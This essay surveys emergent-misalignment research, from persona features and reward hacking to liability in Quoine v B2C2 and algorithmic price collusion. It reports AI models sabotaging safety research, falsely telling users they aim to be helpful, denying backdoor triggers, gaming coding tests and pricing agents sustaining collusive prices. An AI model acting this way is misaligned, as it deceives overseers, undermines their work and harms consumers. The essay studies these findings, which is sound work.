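Later experiments showed how small the adjustment can be. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which researchers produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter of this kind leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of one column of numbers, b, and one row, a:

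W′ = W + ba

In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the researchers would choose 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A change this simple is unlikely to contain a separate instruction for each kind of bad answer. It more likely uses something already in the model.

Work on the weights also suggested a remedy. The same paper describes training that avoids broad misalignment by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A model can therefore learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but ordinary training does not tend to produce this result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce it by varying the learning schedule, but found no run that fitted the training data as well and was clearly better aligned.

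### Features associated with a persona

A group at OpenAI looked for what the training had made use of. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and then with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum of features:

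x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. Of 2.1 million features, the researchers took the 1,000 whose strength had risen most after fine-tuning. They then "steered" the original GPT-4o by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations. Ten features were especially effective at producing misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed such answers.

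Wang and colleagues named the most effective of these the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, provided some further evidence. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded one for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

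The ideas behind this explanation were available beforehand. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had examined an assistant that sometimes played a hostile AI, and found that the training texts with the most influence on two such answers were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. But knowing that models can play villains was not enough to predict that training on insecure code would make one do so.

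Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after the misbehaviour, so a sceptic could say that the features only describe it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers this objection by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, using random directions as a control. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models and obtained misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

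The training may instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various characters as the original model did. If the assistant still became harmful, it would have moved towards a bad character without the model losing the distinctions between characters.

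The persona account has produced the most precise interventions. Developers can monitor the toxic persona feature during training as well as steer with it. In OpenAI's tests, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Misaligned answers began to appear when the bad share was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The effect was also easy to reverse, as further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%.

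### Malice as a trait of the assistant

Evans's own explanation is at the intentional level. When someone uses a chatbot, the network is simulating a character, the assistant, who is normally helpful and honest. Such a character would rarely hide flaws in a beginner's code. Training can make this more probable by making the assistant more malicious, and a malicious character will also behave badly elsewhere. A character who is malicious only when writing Python and otherwise kind would fit the data just as well, but hardly any characters like that appear in the text that models learn from.

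This is an argument about probabilities, and Bayes's theorem makes it more exact:

odds of malice after the data = odds before × (probability of the data given malice ÷ probability given helpfulness)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious in general start at 1 to 1,000, and that such an assistant would hide a flaw in half its answers, compared with 1 in 100 for a helpful one. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 50, so after three of them the odds are 125 to 1 in favour of malice. The spiteful Python programmer might start at 1 to 1,000,000. He fits the examples equally well, so he stays 1,000 times less probable than the generally malicious assistant however many examples the model sees. If the user has asked for the flaw, however, a helpful assistant is just as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the odds of malice don't change.

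The calculation explains the purpose control, but training does not literally work like this. If it did, the assistant would almost always be malicious, and GPT-4o usually was not. Evans suggests that once the model nearly always writes flawed code, the data stop changing the assistant's character, and that the old character survives on questions unlike the training examples. His group did find more misalignment when a question resembled those examples, and little increase when they repeated the training on the same data.

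### Reward hacking and the limits of stated beliefs

Six thousand deliberately flawed answers are an artificial training set. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic that was closer to the company's normal procedure. A group there trained one of the company's Claude models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating, a practice known as reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was reward, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

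Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before the training. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it, so measuring the feature gave some warning of misbehaviour that the main test missed.

If the apparent meaning of an act determines what a model learns from it, developers should be able to reduce the damage by changing that meaning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests two ways of doing so. The first, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt during training that presents the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. The second trains a model beforehand on invented documents so that it will believe cheating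 is compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief when asked directly, under adversarial prompting and in debate, but the belief did not protect it from broader misalignment.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who attributes beliefs to models based on what they say. By ordinary standards of questioning, the model held the belief, but the belief did not have the effect that a similar prompt had. Intentional descriptions can help developers choose an intervention, as inoculation prompting shows, but developers have to test each one by its effects.

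### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a standard for judging descriptions of this kind. He considers a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, which form five black bars with some stray dots. Transmitting it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. People often need only an even shorter description, such as "bars with 25% noise".

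Dennett's main example is a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. An observer could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. Or she could work out the best chess move in her head and accept that she will sometimes be wrong. Dennett had called these choices stances in 1971. Here he adds that the intentional stance succeeds because of order that exists in the behaviour, even if the system contains no separate copy of each belief.

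Malice in the insecure-code model is a noisy pattern, but it still helps predict the model's answers. Even on the eight selected questions, only one answer in five is malicious. If a bookmaker relied on GPT-4o's old record and offered 100 to 1 against malice, someone who bet $1 on each of 100 answers could expect to win $2,000 on 20 of them and lose $80 on the rest. The description also applies to models with different training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27%, 35% and 27% on unrelated questions for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. All three had also become more inclined towards misaligned answers written by the medical model in nine of ten test cases.

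"Malice" is still a rather coarse word for what these models do. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Someone who tracks individual features can therefore predict behaviour that someone who thinks only of malice will miss. Dennett allows for this in his example of two gamblers who both get rich, one by using a simple pattern and tolerating many errors, the other by doing more work to make fewer errors.

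He goes further and claims that two interpretations of a person could predict equally well overall but differ in important cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. "The assistant is malicious" and "the model is playing a villain" might be such a pair. Both predict the same dinner guests, but they seem to predict different behaviour if the model stopped playing a part.

### Role-play and the comparison with ape language

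Murray Shanahan and two co-authors set out the second interpretation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On their account, a chatbot continues a conversation in the role the conversation has given it, drawing on the characters in its training text. A chatbot that declares its love for a user is playing the rejected lover from novels and films. They offered this account as a way to avoid anthropomorphism. But as Shanahan noted in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), it also lets people use many mental terms, because they can say that a character is jealous without attributing jealousy to the network.

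Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more suspicious of such vocabulary. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of language. Enthusiasm for the ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

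Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may do either. If the conflicting instructions had concerned something trivial, such as which dessert to choose, nobody would have called the result self-preservation. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster neither reveals his own desires nor predicts how he behaves off stage.

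Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the insecure-code experiment. Betley's group did choose some of the more striking answers for their figures, but they also counted how often misaligned answers occurred, and their controls could have shown that any training on code had the same effect. The actor comparison also fits poorly, because it suggests that the bad behaviour should stay inside its fictional scenario. The training data contained no fiction, and Anthropic's model also misbehaved in real work. A supporter of the role-play account can fairly reply that the training changed the assistant's character, so the model now plays the new character everywhere. But then the two interpretations differ little in practice, because users only ever deal with the character, and a flaw in their code is just as dangerous if the model wrote it while playing a role.

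Some mental descriptions in this research are harder to defend. Evans's group trained another model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the model tended to deny having a trigger. When they threatened it with a heavy penalty for lying, its answers changed. Evans regards this as some evidence that the model had lied, but he found the results confusing, and its answers depended more on the wording of the prompt than other models' answers did. Saying that the model lied predicts the change no better than saying that its answers vary with the prompt.

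Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that the evidence should match the claim, so a claim about a model's behaviour needs less support than a claim about its cause. They do not reject human terms for model behaviour. Their own tests show that measured misalignment rates can be unreliable. When they scored identical answers using different judge models and cut-offs, the rates ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on two harmless datasets. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5% did.

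Those last figures are close to the 6% that Betley's group reported on its preregistered questions, but they come from a different model and were scored differently. The right comparison for GPT-4o is its own secure-code control, at 1% or 2%. The effect looks real, but a rate of a few per cent in a new model would not by itself be good evidence of malice.

### What a developer could have foreseen

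After the paper appeared, some people said they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the reaction, doubts most of these claims. Before publishing, Evans's group had surveyed researchers who did not know the result, and they did not expect it. Evans calls the survey "little" and knows of no earlier theory that predicted the effect. The survey is still unusually good evidence about foreseeability, because courts and critics usually have to judge what was foreseeable when they already know what happened.

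Suppose that in 2024 a company fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code, and the chatbot told a bored user to take a large number of sleeping pills, the kind of suggestion Evans's group later saw. The company could have foreseen that customers' software would be insecure. If specialists did not expect the wider effect, a reasonable developer could hardly have expected this injury from that training. But the plaintiff could describe the accident more generally, as harmful advice from a chatbot whose safeguards had weakened. That was foreseeable before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment. Gupta and colleagues cite research from 2024 on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safeguards.

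The company could also have found the problem by asking its model a few questions. Rane's point that foresight depends on investigation applies here, but in 2024 nobody had much reason to ask a coding model about topics unrelated to code. Since the findings were published in 2025, a developer who trains a model on bad answers, or on tasks that it can pass by cheating, has had reason to expect misbehaviour well outside those tasks and an easy way to look for it.

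How much more she can foresee depends on her access to the model. A business that fine-tunes a model through another company's online service sees only the answers, and with 5% bad data these may look normal. The company that runs the model can also monitor its features. Before training starts, it may be able to predict which questions will get misaligned answers, since Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question could help predict how aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. But people who know about the general effect may still not foresee every place it will occur. Evans reports that, for internal tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, and that it found some unintended misalignment in them. Its staff had been using the models without noticing the misalignment.

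### A trait and a culprit

Even if calling a model malicious helps to predict what it does, that is not enough to justify blaming it. Dennett's standard requires only that the description compress and predict behaviour, and a chess program meets it without deserving praise for its wins. Blame also requires that the agent knew what it was doing and could have acted otherwise, and none of these experiments tests for that. It is also unclear who would be to blame. Evans describes the misaligned model as a mixture in which the old helpful assistant and several worse characters appear by turns, and OpenAI's researchers could adjust the balance by adding a list of numbers to the model's activations.

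The trait can still affect the responsibility of people who know about it. An owner who knows their dog bites has a reason to check the gate, even though the habit doesn't make the dog guilty. Similarly, a developer who finds in testing that a model answers one question in five maliciously has learned something about the risk of releasing it, whether the malice belongs to a mind, a character or a direction in the activations.

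## A trading program's mistake and whose knowledge counted

A person's knowledge can determine whether a contract is binding, as well as whether she was careless. If a buyer gets the price wrong and the seller notices, the seller usually cannot enforce the contract. Courts in Singapore had to apply this rule to cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made overnight, while nobody was watching.

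Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court heard the case first and held that the trades were binding (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). On appeal, four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020). Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented.

### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It also traded there, using a program that looked up prices on other exchanges and placed orders to buy and sell. Quoine estimated it did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, or keeping offers open so that other people can trade at any time. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer look up prices and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched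 off.

Over the next six days the remaining offers ran low. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from Quoine. The exchange's software regularly calculated what it would cost them to buy the ether back. At the few prices still on offer, the two customers seemed unable to repay their loans, so the software automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

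B2C2, a trading firm, had the best price. Its software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, which Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the software, had entered long before. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's software had no check to stop it from spending about 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

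At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued, citing a term in the exchange's conditions that made a completed order irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake that undid the contracts.

### What B2C2 had to know

In Singapore, a mistake by one party can undo a contract in two ways. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Wilful blindness counts as actual knowledge. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

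The common-law rule covers mistakes about the terms of a contract but not mistakes about its circumstances. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The seller could enforce the sale even if he knew that the trainer believed this. He would have lost only if he knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

Singapore's leading case on the subject, from 2005, also involved computers. An online shop had offered printers at far too low a price. One buyer realised the price was a mistake and alerted his friends, who also placed orders. Computers processed the orders, but people had made the mistake and other people had noticed it. In B2C2's case, by contrast, Thorley observed that nobody knew about the trades until after they had happened.

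### Why the courts looked to the programmer

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange and consider what they would have known and agreed. Thorley thought this wholly artificial, because everyone involved had chosen to trade without people. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted. No person knew anything about the trades then, so on this view a firm could avoid the rule by trading through a program.

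Thorley rejected that argument too, and compared the software to a kitchen blender. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and in his words they had "no mind of their own". A blender's purpose on a given occasion depends on what the cook who switched it on had in mind. But trading software runs unattended for months, so the person who switched it on may know nothing about a particular trade. Thorley therefore looked to the state of mind of the person who had caused the software to work as it did, which was Boonen when he wrote that part of the code.

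Thorley described the program at the level of its algorithm and the programmer at the level of his beliefs and purposes. Thorley found no knowledge in the program itself, so he also considered what the programmer knew.

Boonen knew that the fallback price would reach the market if the exchange ran out of orders. He first set it at a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. Thorley accepted that Boonen's main reasons for setting it were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He did not believe that only a mistaken trader would pay it. Thorley called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and decided that Boonen neither knew nor should have known of the mistake.

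### The majority's test

The majority of the Court of Appeal also considered the programmer's knowledge, but over a longer period. Thorley had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the code, while the majority included anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned up to the moment of the contract. The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes this departure from the earlier judgment. The longer period closes a loophole, since a trader could otherwise write a program in good faith, discover that it was profiting from other people's errors and leave it running. But there was no evidence that anyone at B2C2 had noticed Quoine's fault before the trades.

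Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that it was unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a mistake to a programmer who wrote the program before the mistake happened. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. It asked whether he wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

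The majority then applied its test more narrowly than this answer suggests. It said Boonen would have had the required knowledge only if he had foreseen "a perfect storm of events" that began with the fault in Quoine's program and ended with the trades. Defendants in negligence cases prefer such detailed descriptions. The same event is much easier to foresee when it is described as "someone pays 250 times the market price by mistake".

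Boonen would probably have won under the broader description too, because of the word "only". He thought an extreme turn in the market might also lead to a trade at his price, so he did not think a mistake was the only possible cause. The word "only" makes the test very hard to meet. A programmer who expected 99 in every 100 buyers at such a price to be mistaken would still not know that only a mistaken buyer would accept it.

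The majority also disagreed with Thorley about what the mistake was. He had described it as a mistake about the price, which is a term of the contract, while they described it as a mistake about a circumstance, the false assumption that Quoine's exchange would not fail. Both descriptions seem true, because Pulsar trusted the exchange to work and so never expected to pay such a price. On the majority's description, the common-law defence would have failed whatever Boonen knew.

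### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the common-law rule did not fit, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought the majority had left out the state of the market when the contract was made, which usually matters most. If a human seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will recognise the slip. Boonen's program had no such awareness, but Lord Mance, who wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason why B2C2 should benefit from that.

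He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these trades. If she could have explained them only by some fundamental error, the court could undo them. He thought the answer was especially clear here because B2C2 itself had described the problem as a major breakdown as soon as it saw the trades.

| Opinion | Description of the program | Whose state of mind | Moment |
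|---|---|---|---|
| Thorley | Algorithm: fixed steps that someone wrote | Boonen's | When he wrote the code |
| Majority | Algorithm: fixed steps that someone wrote | Boonen's, or that of whoever ran the program | From the writing of the code to the contract |
| Lord Mance | Function: the price it produced in that market | A reasonable trader's, given the facts | The time of the trades, although he thought it made no difference if she learned the facts earlier |

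The majority's main objection was that Lord Mance's test gave the parties a final review of the trades, which they had agreed to do without. Quoine could easily have kept that right for itself. Thorley listed seven precautions it had failed to take, including a limit on abnormal prices and a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, which it did not add until September 2017. Lord Mance replied that careful drafting could also guard against most of the errors for which the law already gives relief. He added that the exchange is not always at fault, for example if a mouse ate through the cable that supplied Quoine's program with prices.

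A rule that undoes completed trades can also harm people who were not involved in them. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin it got from them on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance preferred equity partly because it would let a court refuse relief where an innocent buyer would suffer, but nobody had raised that objection in this case.

His test seems fairer than the majority's for an error this large, and it means the court doesn't have to work out what a programmer was thinking a year earlier. It is less helpful when a price is 30% too high, because a reasonable trader might attribute that to a mistake, a thin market or a buyer in a hurry.

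### A program that learns its own prices

Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". Both he and the majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, but determinism cannot be the whole reason for looking to the programmer's state of mind. A neural network with fixed weights is also deterministic if nothing random is added to its calculations, and its developers may still have no idea what it will do. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the number 10 himself.

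Suppose that B2C2 had instead trained a network by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. In simulated markets, the network sometimes quotes enormous prices when there are few other offers, and occasionally another trader's software pays them. Training makes the network quote such prices more often. It then makes the same trades with Pulsar and Tomita, but nobody at B2C2 has ever chosen or thought about a fallback price.

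Quoine would find it difficult to meet the majority's test. The engineers had no particular offer in mind when they wrote the training code, so they could hardly have known who would accept it. If they later saw such quotes in the records, understood them and left the network running, their knowledge would count. If they never looked, Quoine could argue that they should have. But relief in equity also requires unconscionable conduct, and according to the 2005 case, nobody can act unconscionably without knowing the facts that make their conduct unconscionable. The majority noticed this tension and left it unresolved. A firm that did not test its network might therefore be safer than one that did, unless a court found wilful blindness.

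Lord Mance's test would apply in the same way, since it does not depend on how the program arrived at its price. But it settles only whether the trades stand, and courts may also have to decide whether anyone at the firm was culpable.

### Looking to the goals that people set

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that human intention is present in every machine-learning system, because somebody has to specify an objective before the system can learn anything. People then make choices about the training data, the setting in which a company deploys the system, the user's instructions and supervision after release. Hilbert would trace a harm through these five layers and divide responsibility according to how specific each person's intention was and what they could have foreseen. The chain of human intention would break only if a system replaced its objective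 with goals not derived from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this.

He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses the probabilities but not the result of any roll. Suppose that the die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01% and suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. His figure is about right for a run of one particular number, such as five sixes:

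(1/6)^5 ≈ 0.013%

But he says the damage does not depend on which number repeats. Six such runs are possible, so the chance of getting any one of them is about 0.08%. As with injuries by AI agents, the general type of event is more likely than any specific version of it.

Hilbert argues that people are liable if their intentional decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk. B2C2's engineers would have chosen to reward profit alone and to put the network on an exchange without price limits. They could have foreseen that it might learn to profit from other traders' errors, even if they did not know which errors.

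The only intention the engineers certainly had was to make money, which is lawful and common to all traders. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend not to intend the means one takes to a chosen end. But Anscombe was writing about means that a person takes, and here the training process produced the means. By her test, the engineers did not intentionally exploit anyone's mistake if they did not know that their network was doing so. Hilbert's account of the hard cases therefore depends mostly on foreseeability, which may be enough for a negligence claim but cannot satisfy a rule that requires actual knowledge.

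### Inferring culpability from how the system operates

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction that starts from the system's behaviour. A court would treat three observable features of the system as stand-ins for human states of mind: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then place these features in a causal diagram to work out how culpable the developers, deployers and users are, without making the system a legal person.

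Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is weak evidence that she intended or knew about the copying. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are legally property. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the system worked and what this reveals about the choices of the people behind it.

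Their approach would use evidence that the court in *Quoine* did not need. Investigators could run the trading network in simulated markets where offers are scarce, with and without customers whose software forces them to buy. If the network raised its prices only when there were forced buyers, that would suggest it had learned to exploit them. If it raised them whenever offers were scarce, its behaviour would be closer to Boonen's fallback price.

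But this evidence is about the network, and the court has to judge the people. The malicious behaviour of the model trained on insecure code looked purposeful, although the researchers had neither intended nor expected it. Similarly, a court that treated the network's exploitation of forced buyers as B2C2's own intent could condemn engineers who had no idea of it. Even if the court treated the exploitation only as evidence, it would still have to find out what the engineers knew. The safety features are a better guide to fault, since the firm decides whether to install a price limit and can explain why it did not.

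### Doing without intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so rules that depend on intention could let people who use these programs escape responsibility. They propose objective standards instead. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or require the people and companies behind a program to take reasonable care in designing and using it.

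B2C2's engineers could then no longer defend themselves by saying they had never thought about forced buyers, because a court would ask what a reasonable firm would have tested and what limits it would have set. This is the most workable of the three proposals for deciding who should pay for an injury. It avoids searching for an intention that may not exist, and Hilbert's account comes close to it in the hard cases anyway.

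A standard of reasonable care fits contract law less well. The 2005 case held that the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care, so a court would have to create one before it could hold B2C2 to that standard towards Pulsar. It would then have to consider Quoine's carelessness too, which was considerable. Lord Mance's test is also objective, but it applies to the trade and does not require anyone to have been careless.

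The strongest objection is that knowledge and intention often mark a moral difference that the law has good reason to preserve. If Boonen had chosen his price to catch traders whose software had failed, he would have been taking advantage of them. A careless engineer whose network learned to do the same would not have been taking advantage of anyone, although Pulsar would have lost just as much. An objective standard can make both of them pay, but a court that used only that standard could not tell them apart. Some prohibitions would also change their meaning without a mental element, such as competition law's ban on price-fixing agreements between rivals.

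## Pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement

Competition law forbids rival sellers to agree on prices, but software may lead them to the same prices without an agreement. Suppose only two shops in a town sell firewood. A bag costs each shop $4, and each can charge $6 or $8. The table gives one shop's weekly sales and profit.

| | Rival charges $6 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
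| Shop charges $6 | 50 bags, $100 | 90 bags, $180 |
| Shop charges $8 | 5 bags, $20 | 40 bags, $160 |

A shop earns more that week by charging $6, whatever its rival charges. But if both charge $6, each earns $100 instead of the $160 each would have earned if both had charged $8.

The owners could meet in secret and agree to charge $8, or they could hire the same pricing service without ever speaking to each other. If both send the service their sales figures, its software can calculate that the shops together earn $320 at $8 and only $200 at $6, and recommend $8 to each.

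The two shops could also each run a separate program that reads the rival's posted price and learns by trial and error. Suppose both programs learn to charge $8 if the two prices were the same last week, and $6 if they differed. A shop that cuts its price to $6 earns an extra $20 in the first week. In the second week both programs charge $6, so the shop earns $60 less than usual. In the third week both go back to $8, leaving the shop $40 worse off overall than if it had not cut its price.

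As with the networks that add, the same function is realised in several ways. Customers are equally badly off in each case, since they buy 80 bags a week instead of 100 and pay $160 more for them. But the owners who met broke the law, while those with separate programs almost certainly did not. Most of the recent lawsuits and statutes concern the shared service.

### Two programs in a simulated market

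In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in a simulation that separate programs can learn to keep prices high. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each chose one of 15 prices every round. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that round by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would have charged about 1.92.

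The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. The entry, Q, was an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updated one entry:

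new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight given to later profit. A program usually charged the price with the highest entry but sometimes picked one at random, less often as time passed. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

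Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. If the firewood shops averaged $151 a week each, Δ would be 51/60, or 85%. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the researchers' representative experiment, Δ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

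To test what kept the prices up, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single round and let both continue as they had learned. From a price of 1.78, for instance, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war was over after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had undercut earned less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged.

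### Punishment or a failure to learn

The same high prices could also arise because a program has experimented too little to learn that undercutting rivals is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak (2008), whose programs restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to later profit. Such programs cannot punish a rival or be deterred by the threat of punishment, so they had probably learned badly.

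Calvano's group therefore ran their own programs without memory, and again with little weight on future profits (a low δ). The profit gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that. The programs' responses to forced price cuts also support the punishment explanation. After a small cut, both programs dropped their prices below the level of the cut before raising them again, which would not be expected of a system merely drifting back to its usual state.

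But some poor learning remained. When the researchers reduced δ further, the profit gain rose slightly, which they attribute to disrupted learning. In their representative experiment, both programs had found the best response to each other in only about half the runs, though in the rest they usually came close. In other work, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that giving Q-learning programs the information that higher prices reduce sales could change the outcome substantially.

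The distinction matters in practice because a business would soon replace a program that missed easy profits, but would have less reason to replace one that had learned to punish price cuts. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain through rewards and punishments, whether or not they have agreed to do so. Members of a secret cartel also punish cheats, so forcing one program to cut its price can show whether the others punish it, but not whether the sellers had an agreement.

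A more practical objection is that Q-learning is too slow. With average settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. They began raising prices much earlier, but a real seller would still lose money while its program experimented, and competitors might exploit it.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in much the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

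The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other pointed out that a price below the competitor's typically leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but much higher under the first version, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The difference came from a small change of emphasis, since agents with the first version also knew that lower prices bring more sales and said so when asked. A later check with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, also produced high prices.

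Fish and colleagues found more concern about price wars in the agents' notes under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether this concern raised prices, they went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than asking a model what it believes, because the inserted words had the effect their meaning suggests.

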